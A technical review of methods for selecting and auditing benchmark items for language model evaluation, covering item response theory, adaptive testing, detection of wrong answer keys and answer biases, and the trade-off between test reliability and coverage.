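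Zhou and colleagues also found in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that slopes tended to be low for very easy and very hard items. These items may separate models less well, but their slope estimates are also the least reliable. If 11 of 12 models pass an item, for example, its estimated slope depends almost entirely on which model failed.

### Items on which weaker models do better

Fitted slopes can hide items that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones. Hofmann and colleagues, like many users of the two-parameter model, require every slope to be above zero, so such an item gets a slope near zero and looks merely uninformative. Its item-rest correlation is negative, which is a good reason to calculate that correlation before fitting any curves.

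*MetaEval*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, uses a measure of discrimination that can be negative. It takes into account both which answer each model chose and whether that answer was right. Each option in a multiple-choice item has a plausibility, and a model picks the option that has the highest plausibility after some random variation. A model either knows the item or doesn't, with a probability that depends on its abilities. Knowing the item adds d, the item's discrimination, to the plausibility of the correct option.

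Suppose an item has four options that start out equally plausible. A model without the relevant ability picks the right one 25% of the time. A model with that ability does so with probability e^d / (e^d + 3), where d is how much the ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer. This probability is 71% when d is 2 and 95% when d is 4. If d is −1, it is 11%, so models with the ability do worse than models that guess.

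Wang and colleagues used results for 213 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and fitted the measure to 80% of them. They sorted the items in each of five benchmarks into five groups by d. Model rankings on the highest-d group had an average correlation of 0.90 with rankings on the full benchmark, partly because the full benchmark includes that group. The standard deviation of scores was 17% larger in the highest-d group than in the lowest.

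Many items in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a set of multi-step reasoning problems) had negative d, and rankings on the lowest group correlated negatively with the full ranking. On GPQA, that group had an unexpectedly wide spread of scores, so choosing GPQA items by variance would select many that favour weaker models. An item might favour weaker models because its answer key is wrong, for example, but finding the reason requires inspecting the item.

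Giving high-d items more weight in the score changed some rankings. On MuSR, two of the top ten models moved by five places, while on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the top six kept their places. To build the short tests in *MetaEval*, Wang and colleagues group items with similar overall profiles and keep one from each group, rather than simply taking the items with the highest d. In nearly all cases, this predicted full scores better than grouping items by their raw pattern of right and wrong answers. With 125 GPQA items, however, grouping by raw patterns gave an average error of 2.1%, compared with 2.7% for profiles.

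### Choosing each item during the test

If the most informative items depend on a model's ability, no fixed set can be best for every model. In Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, each model gets its own items:

1. Fit the two-parameter model to past results, to obtain a slope and a difficulty for each item.
2. Run a first item, which is the same for every model, and estimate the model's ability from the result.
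3. Find the unused item with the most information at that ability, run it, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat step 3 until the planned number of items is complete.

A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. Two models may share only the first item, so their raw percentages are not comparable and the estimated ability serves as the score.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item curves to results from 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested Fluid Benchmarking on six other models. They ran six benchmarks on 61 to 94 copies of each model, saved at different points in training. They compared Fluid Benchmarking with plain accuracy and with ability estimates, both computed from randomly chosen items.

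They measured validity by how far apart a model's ranks were on two benchmarks that test the same capability, such as ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They also measured fluctuation, which is how much the score moved up and down between successive copies of the model, relative to the score's overall change during training. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
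|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Ability, random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | Accuracy, random items | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Ability, random items | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring by ability instead of accuracy, and most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing items to suit the model. Fluid Benchmarking also chose fewer items with wrong answer keys, because such items tend to have low slopes. On MMLU, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while the sets that Fluid Benchmarking chose contained 0.01.

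These results address a 2024 criticism by Madaan and colleagues, who wrote of a "false promise" of item response theory because short tests built with it made scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in tinyBenchmarks, which uses fixed sets of 100 items and had a fluctuation of 30.5, against 19.8 for random items. They attribute this to the fixed sets rather than the theory. Their evidence comes from models in training, whose ability changes enormously between the first checkpoint and the last, so adapting the items should matter less for finished models that are close in ability.

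The method works less well when a new model is better than every panel model. Items that no panel model passed all receive the same maximum difficulty. The test soon reaches those items and then has no basis for choosing among them, so Hofmann and colleagues advise refitting the curves regularly with new results.

A benchmark builder who needs the same items for every model can still use the information formula. The builder calculates each item's information at several ability levels, from the weakest model of interest to somewhat above the strongest, and picks the most informative items at each level. This set will include steep items with pass rates near 10% or 90%, which ranking by variance would leave out.

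### How far to trust the fitted curves

A small panel gives very little evidence about any one curve. The statistical model in *Lost in Benchmarks?* has four parameters per item (slope, difficulty, guessing rate and an upper limit on success), which are estimated from only 12 right-or-wrong results. Some items have no best-fitting slope. If every AI model above a certain ability passes and every one below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the slope grows. The estimate then depends on a prior, an assumption about likely values that the analyst adds in advance.

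The most extensive test of the problem is a simulation study, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). It took realistic item properties and abilities from six benchmarks, generated artificial results from them, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered those properties and abilities under 18,000 conditions. Traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when the panel of models was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve. AI panels often have both features, since they tend to contain few models, clustered into weak and strong groups. One of the four methods was a neural estimator of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* uses.

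In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) found in simulations that the standard errors of slopes and difficulties shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. Rerunning the same models reduces noise but doesn't count as adding models, and closely related models add less information than independent ones.

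As a partial remedy, they also suggest recording the probability a model gives to the correct option, instead of only whether it was right. In a simulation, adding 50 models with these probabilities to a panel of 100 with right-or-wrong results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with right-or-wrong results. The simulation assumed that the probabilities were less noisy than the right-or-wrong results and had the same average. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and they aren't directly available for a model that reasons before answering.

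*Learning More from Less* reports mixed results for a method based on item response theory when the panel had only ten models. With 20 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the method ranked new models slightly less well than random items did (a correlation of 0.786 against 0.793), but it estimated their full scores better (an average error of 6.8 percentage points against 8.7).

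Larger panels with richer data give more stable results. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to results on 820 reasoning problems from 53 combinations of an AI model and a thinking level. Five AI judges gave partial credit for the answers, usually over five attempts per problem. When Patel and colleagues left out one combination, refitted every curve and scored the missing one, its estimated ability changed by at most 0.063 on a scale where the models spanned about 3 units. This check is somewhat lenient because the same model often stayed in the panel at other thinking levels.

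In *GIM*, ability estimates were more stable across judges than item slopes were, with average correlations of 0.996 and 0.910. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, slopes fitted on random parts of the data had correlations of only 0.74 to 0.82 with slopes fitted on all of it, even with the same panel. Errors in single slopes matter little when an ability estimate uses hundreds of items, but a tester who keeps only the 50 steepest items will tend to pick ones whose slopes were overestimated by chance. A fit that scores models well may therefore be less reliable for choosing items.

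Another objection would apply even if the estimates were perfect. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI tests mean by capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different slopes. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on the sum of the slopes of the items a model gets right. If one model passes only an item with a slope of 2 and another passes only an item with a slope of 0.5, the first gets the higher estimate. Someone who cares equally about both items may prefer plain accuracy. The choice made little difference in *GIM*, where abilities and average scores had a correlation of about 0.99.

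An item's slope also depends as much on the panel of models tested as on the item itself. Takayama and Shimizu fitted curves to MMLU results from about 6,500 models, most of them openly available. The slope was zero for 5 of 193 items in high school government and politics and for 121 of 270 in high school mathematics, where the typical item was far too hard for the average model in the panel. Removing every item with a slope of zero would eliminate nearly half of the high school mathematics questions, including some that might separate stronger models well.

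## Finding items that separate models for the wrong reasons

Models can score differently on an item because its answer key is wrong, because the marking program missed some of their answers, or because some of them saw the question in training. Some of these faults leave a recognisable pattern in the response matrix, but others give the same numbers as a sound item, and a tester can find them only by reading the models' answers.

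### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

Suppose half the models in a large panel are strong and half are weak, and an item has four options. The weak models guess, so 25% of them pass whether or not the answer key is right. The table gives the expected results for five such items.

| Item | Strong models that pass | Weak models that pass | Variance | High-low difference | Strong models' answers |
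|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100% | 25% | 0.234 | +0.75 | All on the keyed option |
| Wrong key | 0% | 25% | 0.109 | −0.25 | All on one other option |
| Two defensible answers | 50% | 25% | 0.234 | +0.25 | Half on the keyed option, half on one other |
| Sound, but only a third of strong models know it | 50% | 25% | 0.234 | +0.25 | Half on the keyed option, a sixth on each of the others |
| Sound, but half the strong models refuse | 50% | 25% | 0.234 | +0.25 | Half on the keyed option, half missing |

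A discrimination check catches the item with the wrong answer key, because weak models score higher on it than strong ones. The item's variance is also fairly low, so a ranking by variance would probably leave it out.

The item with two defensible answers passes both screens. Its variance equals that of the sound item, and strong models still do better on it than weak ones. Requiring a larger gap between strong and weak models would exclude it, but would also exclude the hard item that a third of the strong models can answer. Repeated runs don't always help either. If each strong model sticks to one interpretation of the question, the variance that persists across runs is 0.141 for both the ambiguous item and the sound one.

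The strong models' wrong answers are more informative. The models all choose the same option if the question has two defensible answers, but their choices are spread over the three options marked wrong if they are guessing. Testers should therefore record which option each model chose as well as whether it was marked correct.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that if a single ability drives success on every item and all items have the same slope, no item should correlate negatively with another item or with the total score. A negative correlation therefore suggests that an item is faulty or that the items measure more than one ability.

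*BenchBench* (2026) compared negative discrimination with human judgement, but its sample was too small to show whether the two agree. Two reviewers found fatal flaws in only 5 of 146 machine-written items. Across the six systems that wrote the items, the correlation between the flaw rate and the rate of negative discrimination was 0.40, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to 1.00.

### Auditing the answer key

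A much larger test comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks are ordinary multiple-choice tests. Others ask a model to choose the best of several responses to a request, and the key records which response is supposed to be best. Their curve for each item is

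P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the pass rate of very weak models and d is the pass rate of very strong ones. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. For an item with a wrong key, it should be close to 0. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability θ, using only items that have a correlation above 0.2 with the rest of their part of the benchmark.
2. Keep those abilities fixed and fit every item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0.
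3. Flag the items that the second curve fits better, and rank them by how much better it fits.

The method flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge each key by comparing the explanations of models that agreed with it to those of models that disagreed. Excluding items that GPT-5.4 classified as a matter of taste, 95% of the top 200 had wrong keys by its judgment. Counting those items as faulty, 81% of flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of unflagged items. These judgments are not fully independent, since GPT-5.4 may share other strong models' mistakes. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand, except those in GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes supported a key when the question had no single best answer.

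A simpler check, ranking items from the lowest item-rest correlation up, did almost as well as the new method among the top-ranked items. In the top 100, 98% of items had wrong answer keys under either method. In the top 200, the share was 88% for the simpler check and 95% for the new method. Both methods need a reasonably large panel of models. The new method's precision in its top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Neither method is designed to catch an ambiguous item that strong models still pass more often than weak ones.

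Land and Bikel traced the faults to three sources:

- **Mechanical labelling rules.** RM-Bench, a test of how well models judge responses, pairs a very short correct response with a detailed one that contains a planted error. The short response is often too short to be useful. In one case, it answered a request for a program by restating the request. The audit flagged 32% of the items in the hardest chat section.
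- **Errors copied from older benchmarks.** A calculus problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. The MMLU-Pro version marks 198.7 metres as correct, and JudgeBench, a later benchmark, inherited the mistake.
- **Questions with no single best answer.** In a GSM8K problem, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and each later hour is "twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if the later hours are $30 each, but $105 if the price keeps doubling. The key accepts only $75, while most models chose $105.

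The audit also found 27 items that every generative model had failed. Land and Bikel judged 22 of them to have wrong answer keys and the other five to be matters of taste. A tester who keeps such items for stronger future models should check the answer keys first.

### Items that larger models fail and smaller ones pass

Qian and colleagues look for faults by counting inversions, where a smaller model answers an item correctly and a larger one of the same family does not. They assume the larger model is stronger, so they don't have to estimate ability from the benchmark itself. Their 11 models give ten same-family comparisons per item. Converting their scores back through their formula gives inversions in about 12% of comparisons on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, and about 1% on ARC.

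Some inversions happen by chance. If two models both guess on a four-option item, there is about a 19% chance (3/16) that the larger one fails and the smaller one passes. A single inversion is therefore weak evidence against an item, but repeated inversions in several model families are much stronger evidence.

Counting inversions is still useful for choosing items. Qian and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of items and measured how closely the resulting model rankings agreed. The average agreement was 0.51 for items of medium difficulty, which have high variance, and 0.69 for items chosen for both a wide spread of scores and few inversions. Both sets had the same spread of scores and the same agreement with the full ranking (0.93). Part of the gain comes from counting inversions on largely the same models that were ranked.

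### Preference for certain answers

A model that favours one answer will do well on items where that answer is correct. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Its statistical method places models and items on a map. The log-odds that a model passes an item equal the model's overall level, plus the item's easiness, minus the distance between the model and the item on the map. Items are close together if the same models do unexpectedly well on them.

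Within a task, items with the same correct answer often clustered together. Luo and colleagues measured how often an item's ten nearest neighbours shared its correct answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always. The score was 0.96 for yes/no items, 0.89 for true/false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options. In a task called Web of Lies, one model passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and failed all 128 whose answer was "No". Another model did the reverse. A model would get these results by always giving the same answer, although the data include only whether each answer was correct, not the answer itself.

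Such habits can distort the results of both screens. Suppose half a panel always answers "Yes" to these 250 items and half always answers "No". Every item then has the maximum variance of 0.25. The models that answer "No" score slightly higher, because "No" is correct for 128 items and "Yes" for 122, so every "No" item has a correlation of 1 with the rest of the test and every "Yes" item has a correlation of −1. A discrimination screen would keep only the "No" items, and models that always answer "No" would then score 100%. Comparing each model's accuracy on items with different correct answers reveals the problem.

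The way an evaluator scores answers also affects clustering by correct answer. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues gave 18 models 2,399 items from BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. The prompt listed lettered options, and the evaluator chose either the letter or the option text that the model gave the highest probability. Clustering was stronger with letters by 0.09 on the same scale, or by 0.06 without one very weak model. Printing the letters but scoring the text did not increase clustering.

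This comparison is limited because letters are much shorter than option texts, which affects their probabilities, and the evaluator did not adjust for length. When Luo and colleagues reassigned the letters, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time, so a preference for certain letters does not fully explain their answers.

Answer preferences can have a large effect on rankings. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model had almost the same BBH total, 3,253 and 3,239. Removing the estimated effect of preferences from the scores moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. But such a correction may not improve the ranking. In the separate experiment, 17 models' rankings by letter had a correlation of 0.98 with their rankings by text, and correcting the letter scores for preferences lowered the correlation to 0.88.

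Rotating the options tests for letter preferences more directly. Ali (2026, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*) gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. After overall ability, the largest pattern in the results followed the letter of the correct answer, and it moved with the letter when the options rotated. The pattern depended heavily on one small Llama model, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. One unusual model in a panel can therefore affect the spread of scores on many items.

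Ali's remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all four rotations. A model that guesses with any fixed letter preference then passes at most one time in 256, because the product of four probabilities that add up to 1 is largest when each is 1/4. This requires running each item four times. The rule may not fully remove the effect of a letter preference that also sways answers the model partly knows.

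### Unreadable answers and refusals

A marking program often has to find the answer in a longer reply, and it may mark the reply wrong if it can't. If it marks half the panel's replies wrong on an item that every model answered correctly, the item's variance rises from 0 to 0.25. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program that searches for fixed text patterns found no answer in 97.6% of the ARC-Challenge replies from a EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion parameters. It found one in practically all the replies from the version with nine billion. When the program fails mainly on weaker models' replies, this fault also raises an item's discrimination.

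A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it has this problem. On MMLU-Pro, the program missed 47.4% of replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 26.0% from a 1-billion-parameter one. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule worked on over 95% of replies for most models, but on only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. Even a low overall rate of unreadable replies can affect many items. In Ali's study, only 1.3% of replies were unreadable, but they involved 217 of the 500 questions.

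Fixing the program that extracts answers doesn't necessarily change the ranking of models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rescored answers to Korean questions with better extraction, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. It had originally chosen to count answers the program couldn't read as wrong, because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. But averages can hide changes in single items, so anyone selecting items should list the replies the program couldn't read for each item, read them, and recalculate the item's variance.

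A refusal also scores zero, even if the model could have answered. Refusals are most likely on sensitive subjects, such as a chemistry question that resembles a request for a weapon. In the response matrix, a refusal looks like an ordinary error, so it needs a separate code in the data. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this for questionnaires in Chinese and English, testing separately whether the language changes the models' scores and whether it changes which items they answer. A tester can calculate an item's variance with and without non-answers to see how much of the spread they cause.

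### Leaked test data

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may answer from memory. A discrimination screen may even favour leaked items, because models trained on them do well on all of them. The items then correlate strongly with one another, and with the total score if they make up much of the test.

Items with wrong keys can help detect a leak, since a model has little reason to agree with a wrong key unless it has learned that key or the rule behind it. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Testers can't tell which from the answers alone, so the next step is to search the training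 data. Items with known wrong keys are worth keeping for this check even after they are removed from the score.

Another check is to withhold information that the question requires. Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) built *CoverBench*, a benchmark in which models judge whether a claim is true according to an accompanying document. They showed models only the claims and favoured examples that at least two models got wrong. A model that answers correctly without the document must have guessed, used a shortcut in the wording, or seen the example before.

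### Habits shared by one model family

Models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models. If 60% of a panel belongs to one family and only that family passes an item, the item's variance is 0.24. If the family is also stronger overall, the item will have good discrimination too.

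A tester can find such items by comparing how models of equal ability from different families score on each item. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this for five families on five benchmarks. They estimated how much each item favoured or hurt each family after allowing for the models' abilities. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest family differences, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. To avoid circular results, they chose items using models from one group of owners and scored models from another.

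The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the benchmarks, the order changed for 31% to 47% of pairs of models that came from different families and had full scores within one percentage point of each other. Random selections of the same size and mix reversed only 11% to 25% of such pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the results were no different from random selection.

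Zheng and Yang do not recommend deleting the items that favour a family. Their adjustment may have missed real differences in ability, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks. Two AI annotators who were not told which items favoured a family found no type of content that reliably explained the differences. A family effect is a good reason to add models from other families to the panel and to distrust narrow leads, but it doesn't show that an item is faulty.

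### Agreement among models and the skill being tested

Even an item with none of these faults may separate models by something other than the skill the benchmark is named for. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with students on 793 Cambridge reading questions. Trials with students had already measured how well each question separated stronger readers from weaker ones. Chen and colleagues had 42 models answer the questions under four prompts each, and calculated item-rest correlations from the results.

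Within each level of English, the two measures of discrimination had a rank correlation of only 0.231. Wrong options are supposed to attract weaker readers more than stronger ones, but how well they did this among models barely correlated with how well they did it among students (0.086).

The models' results were still of some use for screening. The fifth of questions that discriminated least among models included 38% of the fifth that discriminated least among students, compared with 20% expected by chance. Models differ in architecture and training data as well as reading skill, so a question may separate them well without separating students, or the reverse. High discrimination across a panel means that models with higher scores on the rest of the test tend to do better on that question. Showing that reading skill explains the difference requires other evidence, such as expert judgement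 of the questions or results from a different kind of reading task.

### When strong models fall into a valid trap

Deleting the items that strong models fail can be circular, because it assumes those models are right. Some sound questions contain a tempting wrong answer that only a fairly capable model will find. If every strong model chooses that answer and weak models guess among four options, the strong models' pass rate is 0% and the weak models' is 25%, the same as when the answer key is wrong.

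Land and Bikel found likely examples in GPQA Diamond, which includes only questions that two experts answered correctly. Their method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in their data. Weaker models answered these almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel assumed the answer keys were correct without checking them, so some of the six may still be faulty. They treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not as proof of an error. Even when many strong models reject a key, it may be correct, because accurate models tend to share mistakes.

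Removing these items automatically would also exaggerate the gap between models. Suppose a strong model and a weak model take a 100-item test. Both pass 60 items and both fail 10. Only the strong model passes another 20, and only the weak model passes the other 10, so their scores are 80% and 70%. Removing the 10 items that only the weak model passes raises the strong model's score to 89% and lowers the weak model's to 67%. The gap grows from 10 points to 22, whether or not those items were faulty. Qian and colleagues order models by size, which avoids taking the order from the benchmark itself, but this method would still count a trap for larger models as a fault.

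Benchmark developers should therefore delete an item only if the question, the key or the marking is defective. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions and selected for expert review 20 of the questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. Its developers left the questions that needed revision out of the reported scores, but plan to restore them once experts have corrected them. Including questions with no sign of a problem is good practice, because reviewers who see only suspect questions may expect to find errors. Reviewers should also answer each question before they see the key or the models' answers.

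### Choosing items without relying on the key

Jacovi and colleagues wanted difficult examples for CoverBench, but knew that picking the ones models got wrong would also favour examples with wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and a model gives the true answer 80% of the time. Its answer will disagree with the label on 80% of the wrongly labelled examples and 20% of the others. Wrongly labelled examples would make up 17% of the apparent mistakes, more than three times their share of the whole set.

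They instead looked for examples on which two models of similar ability disagreed. Each claim is either true or false, so when the models disagree, one of them must be right, whatever the label. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of correctly labeled examples and 32% of mislabeled ones, so the share of wrong labels in the selected set stays at 5%.

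On two-way questions, a wrong answer key does not change the variance in scores across models. Reversing the key changes the pass rate from p to 1 − p, which leaves the variance, p(1 − p), the same. Ranking these items by variance therefore neither favours wrong keys nor removes them. With four options, two models can disagree and both be wrong, so a wrong key can change the variance. Ambiguous claims can also make models disagree, and the final score still depends on the answer key.

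Jacovi and colleagues therefore checked ten random examples by hand from each of their source datasets. They dropped one dataset because it had too many wrong labels, and found at most one error in the sample from each dataset they kept. Ten examples can reveal only severe problems. If a quarter of a dataset's labels were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain at most one error about 24% of the time. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester would need to check about 60 random examples and find no errors.

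## Choosing a set of items that still covers the subject

Items that each pass every check for discrimination and faults can still make a poor test together, because several may separate the same models or cover the same narrow topic. A test builder therefore has to compare each candidate item with those already in the set.

### Good items that make a poor set

Suppose six models are ranked from strongest to weakest, and a builder can choose between two sets of five items. In the repeated set, only the top three models pass each item. In the graded set, only the strongest model passes the first item, only the top two pass the second, and so on up to the fifth, which only the weakest model fails.

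| | Repeated set | Graded set |
|---|---|---|
| Results, strongest to weakest | 111000 on all five items | 100000, 110000, 111000, 111100, 111110 |
| Average item variance | 0.25 | 0.194 |
| Total scores | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Variance of total scores | 6.25 | 2.92 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Pairs of models separated | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The graded set ranks all six models. The repeated set ranks them no better than one of its items would, because all five items separate the same nine pairs of models, even though each item has the maximum variance.

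Neither the spread of the total scores nor Cronbach's alpha reveals the problem. The spread is larger for the repeated set. Alpha, a common measure of reliability, rises as items agree more and reaches its maximum of 1 for the repeated set. For n items, it equals n/(n − 1) × (1 − the sum of the item variances / the variance of the total).

Using several items that split the models into the same two halves reduces the effect of chance. If chance independently reverses each result 20% of the time, one item puts a given model in the correct half 80% of the time, and the majority result from five such items is correct 94% of the time. However, all five items measure only whether a model belongs in the top half.

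### When items agree too much

Test theorists met this problem in the 1940s. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) quotes Gulliksen's 1945 method for maximising a test's reliability and variance, which is to choose items that correlate highly with each other and all have pass rates near 50%. Gulliksen also saw that, at the extreme, this method gives half the examinees zero and the other half full marks. Loevinger named the problem the *attenuation paradox* in 1954. Beyond some point, making a test more reliable makes it less valid, meaning that its scores follow ability less closely.

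Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, worked out where that point lies. Tucker assumed that ability follows a bell curve, that all items are equivalent, and that the chance of passing rises with ability along a smooth S-shaped curve. For a test of 100 items, scores correlated best with ability when the correlation between items was below 0.3. For items that half the examinees pass, the same assumptions give these values:

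| Correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, a score shows only which half of the group an examinee belongs to. Too little agreement between items can do more damage than too much. Engelhard quotes Tucker's advice in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that it is safer for item reliabilities to be too high than too low. Short tests need more agreement than long ones. With ten items instead of 100, the best correlation between items is about 0.5.

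Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that people often exaggerated how much the paradox affects real examinations. Using a measure of correlation that allows for curved relationships made the effect smaller but didn't remove it. Lord's main objection was that one validity figure for a whole group averages over very different examinees. A test's usefulness depends on how well it separates examinees at the ability level where someone has to make a decision, which is the reasoning behind item information.

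Benchmark builders can avoid the paradox by varying the difficulty of the items. No result in the graded set contradicts the order of the models, yet the set still ranks all six. The paradox arises when items agree closely and are also equally difficult, as happens when a builder takes the most discriminating items from a narrow band of pass rates.

### A broad test or a precise one

Tucker's items all measured a single ability. Most benchmarks cover several, so choosing items that correlate with each other narrows the subject matter. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, using 241 questions on health knowledge. 520 people had each answered some of them. The researchers built three 75-question tests, each with 15 questions from each of five areas. One test maximised consistency, one maximised coverage, and one balanced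 the two.

In the consistent test, 12 of the 15 questions on healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and none were about drug use or hygiene. The broadest test included all these topics, but its questions barely correlated (0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 in the consistent test). Overall consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 for the consistent test, 0.38 for the broadest test and 0.63 for the balanced test. The balanced test therefore kept most of the consistency, though it still favoured nutrition.

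Steger and colleagues used low correlations between questions as a proxy for coverage. Low correlations can also come from guessing or faulty answer keys, so a builder who uses this method has to remove bad questions first. The study had no separate data on health outcomes, so it could not show which test was most useful.

Where there is an outside result to predict, a formula shows why variety helps. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, give the correlation between a total score X and an outcome Y as

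ρ(X, Y) = Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(i, Y) / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ σⱼ ρ(i, j)),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of item i and ρ stands for a correlation. The top line grows when items correlate with the outcome, and the bottom line grows when they correlate with each other. Take two items with equal spread, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, their total has a correlation of 0.53 with the outcome. Replacing one with a weaker item, which has a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome and 0.2 with the other item, raises that figure to 0.58.

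Smits and colleagues compared two ways of choosing five of ten questions from a depression questionnaire, using the diagnoses of 242 patients. The most reliable set of five and the set that best predicted the diagnosis shared only one question. The predictive set included the question that correlated least with both the diagnosis and the rest of the questionnaire.

Psychologists call the choice between broad and precise tests the *bandwidth-fidelity dilemma*. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, argued for using broad personality measures to predict overall job performance. A reply, *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, argued from the same data that several narrow measures together predict better and are easier to interpret.

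A benchmark builder can give each capability its own score, but this takes more items. If 100 items cover five capabilities equally, each score rests on 20 items. For a model that passes half of those 20, the standard error is about 11 percentage points if the items are a random sample.

### One list for the whole benchmark

The simplest procedure ranks every item by discrimination and keeps the highest-ranked. It is easy to run and explain, and it gives the most items to whatever separates the panel best. But it does not protect small subjects, because the total score mostly reflects large ones.

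Suppose a benchmark has 90 mathematics items and ten medicine items, all with equal variance. Items in the same subject have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, and items in different subjects have a correlation of 0.05. The item-rest correlation is then 0.43 for each mathematics item and 0.15 for each medicine item, although the items are equally good within their subjects. A cutoff of 0.2 would remove every medicine item. Calculating the correlations within each subject gives 0.44 for mathematics and 0.37 for medicine, which removes most of the gap.

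*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) ranked about 61,000 items from 35 benchmarks in a single list, by their correlation with models' overall scores, and kept the top 80. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. Estimates of models' overall scores from these 80 items were off by an average of 40% of the true score, compared with 8% for random items. Lists made this way tended to take most of their items from one benchmark. The small panel of models made the error worse, because only 12 of the 18 models were available for choosing items in each trial, so many of the highest correlations among 61,000 items must have arisen by chance.

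Overall scores can also hide poor coverage. If a short test puts a model at 70% in mathematics and 50% in coding when the true figures are both 60%, the average is correct even though each score is off by 10 points. With 80 random items, Yao and colleagues found an average error of 8% in the overall score but 21% in the scores for single capabilities. Test builders who promise coverage should therefore check the error for each capability.

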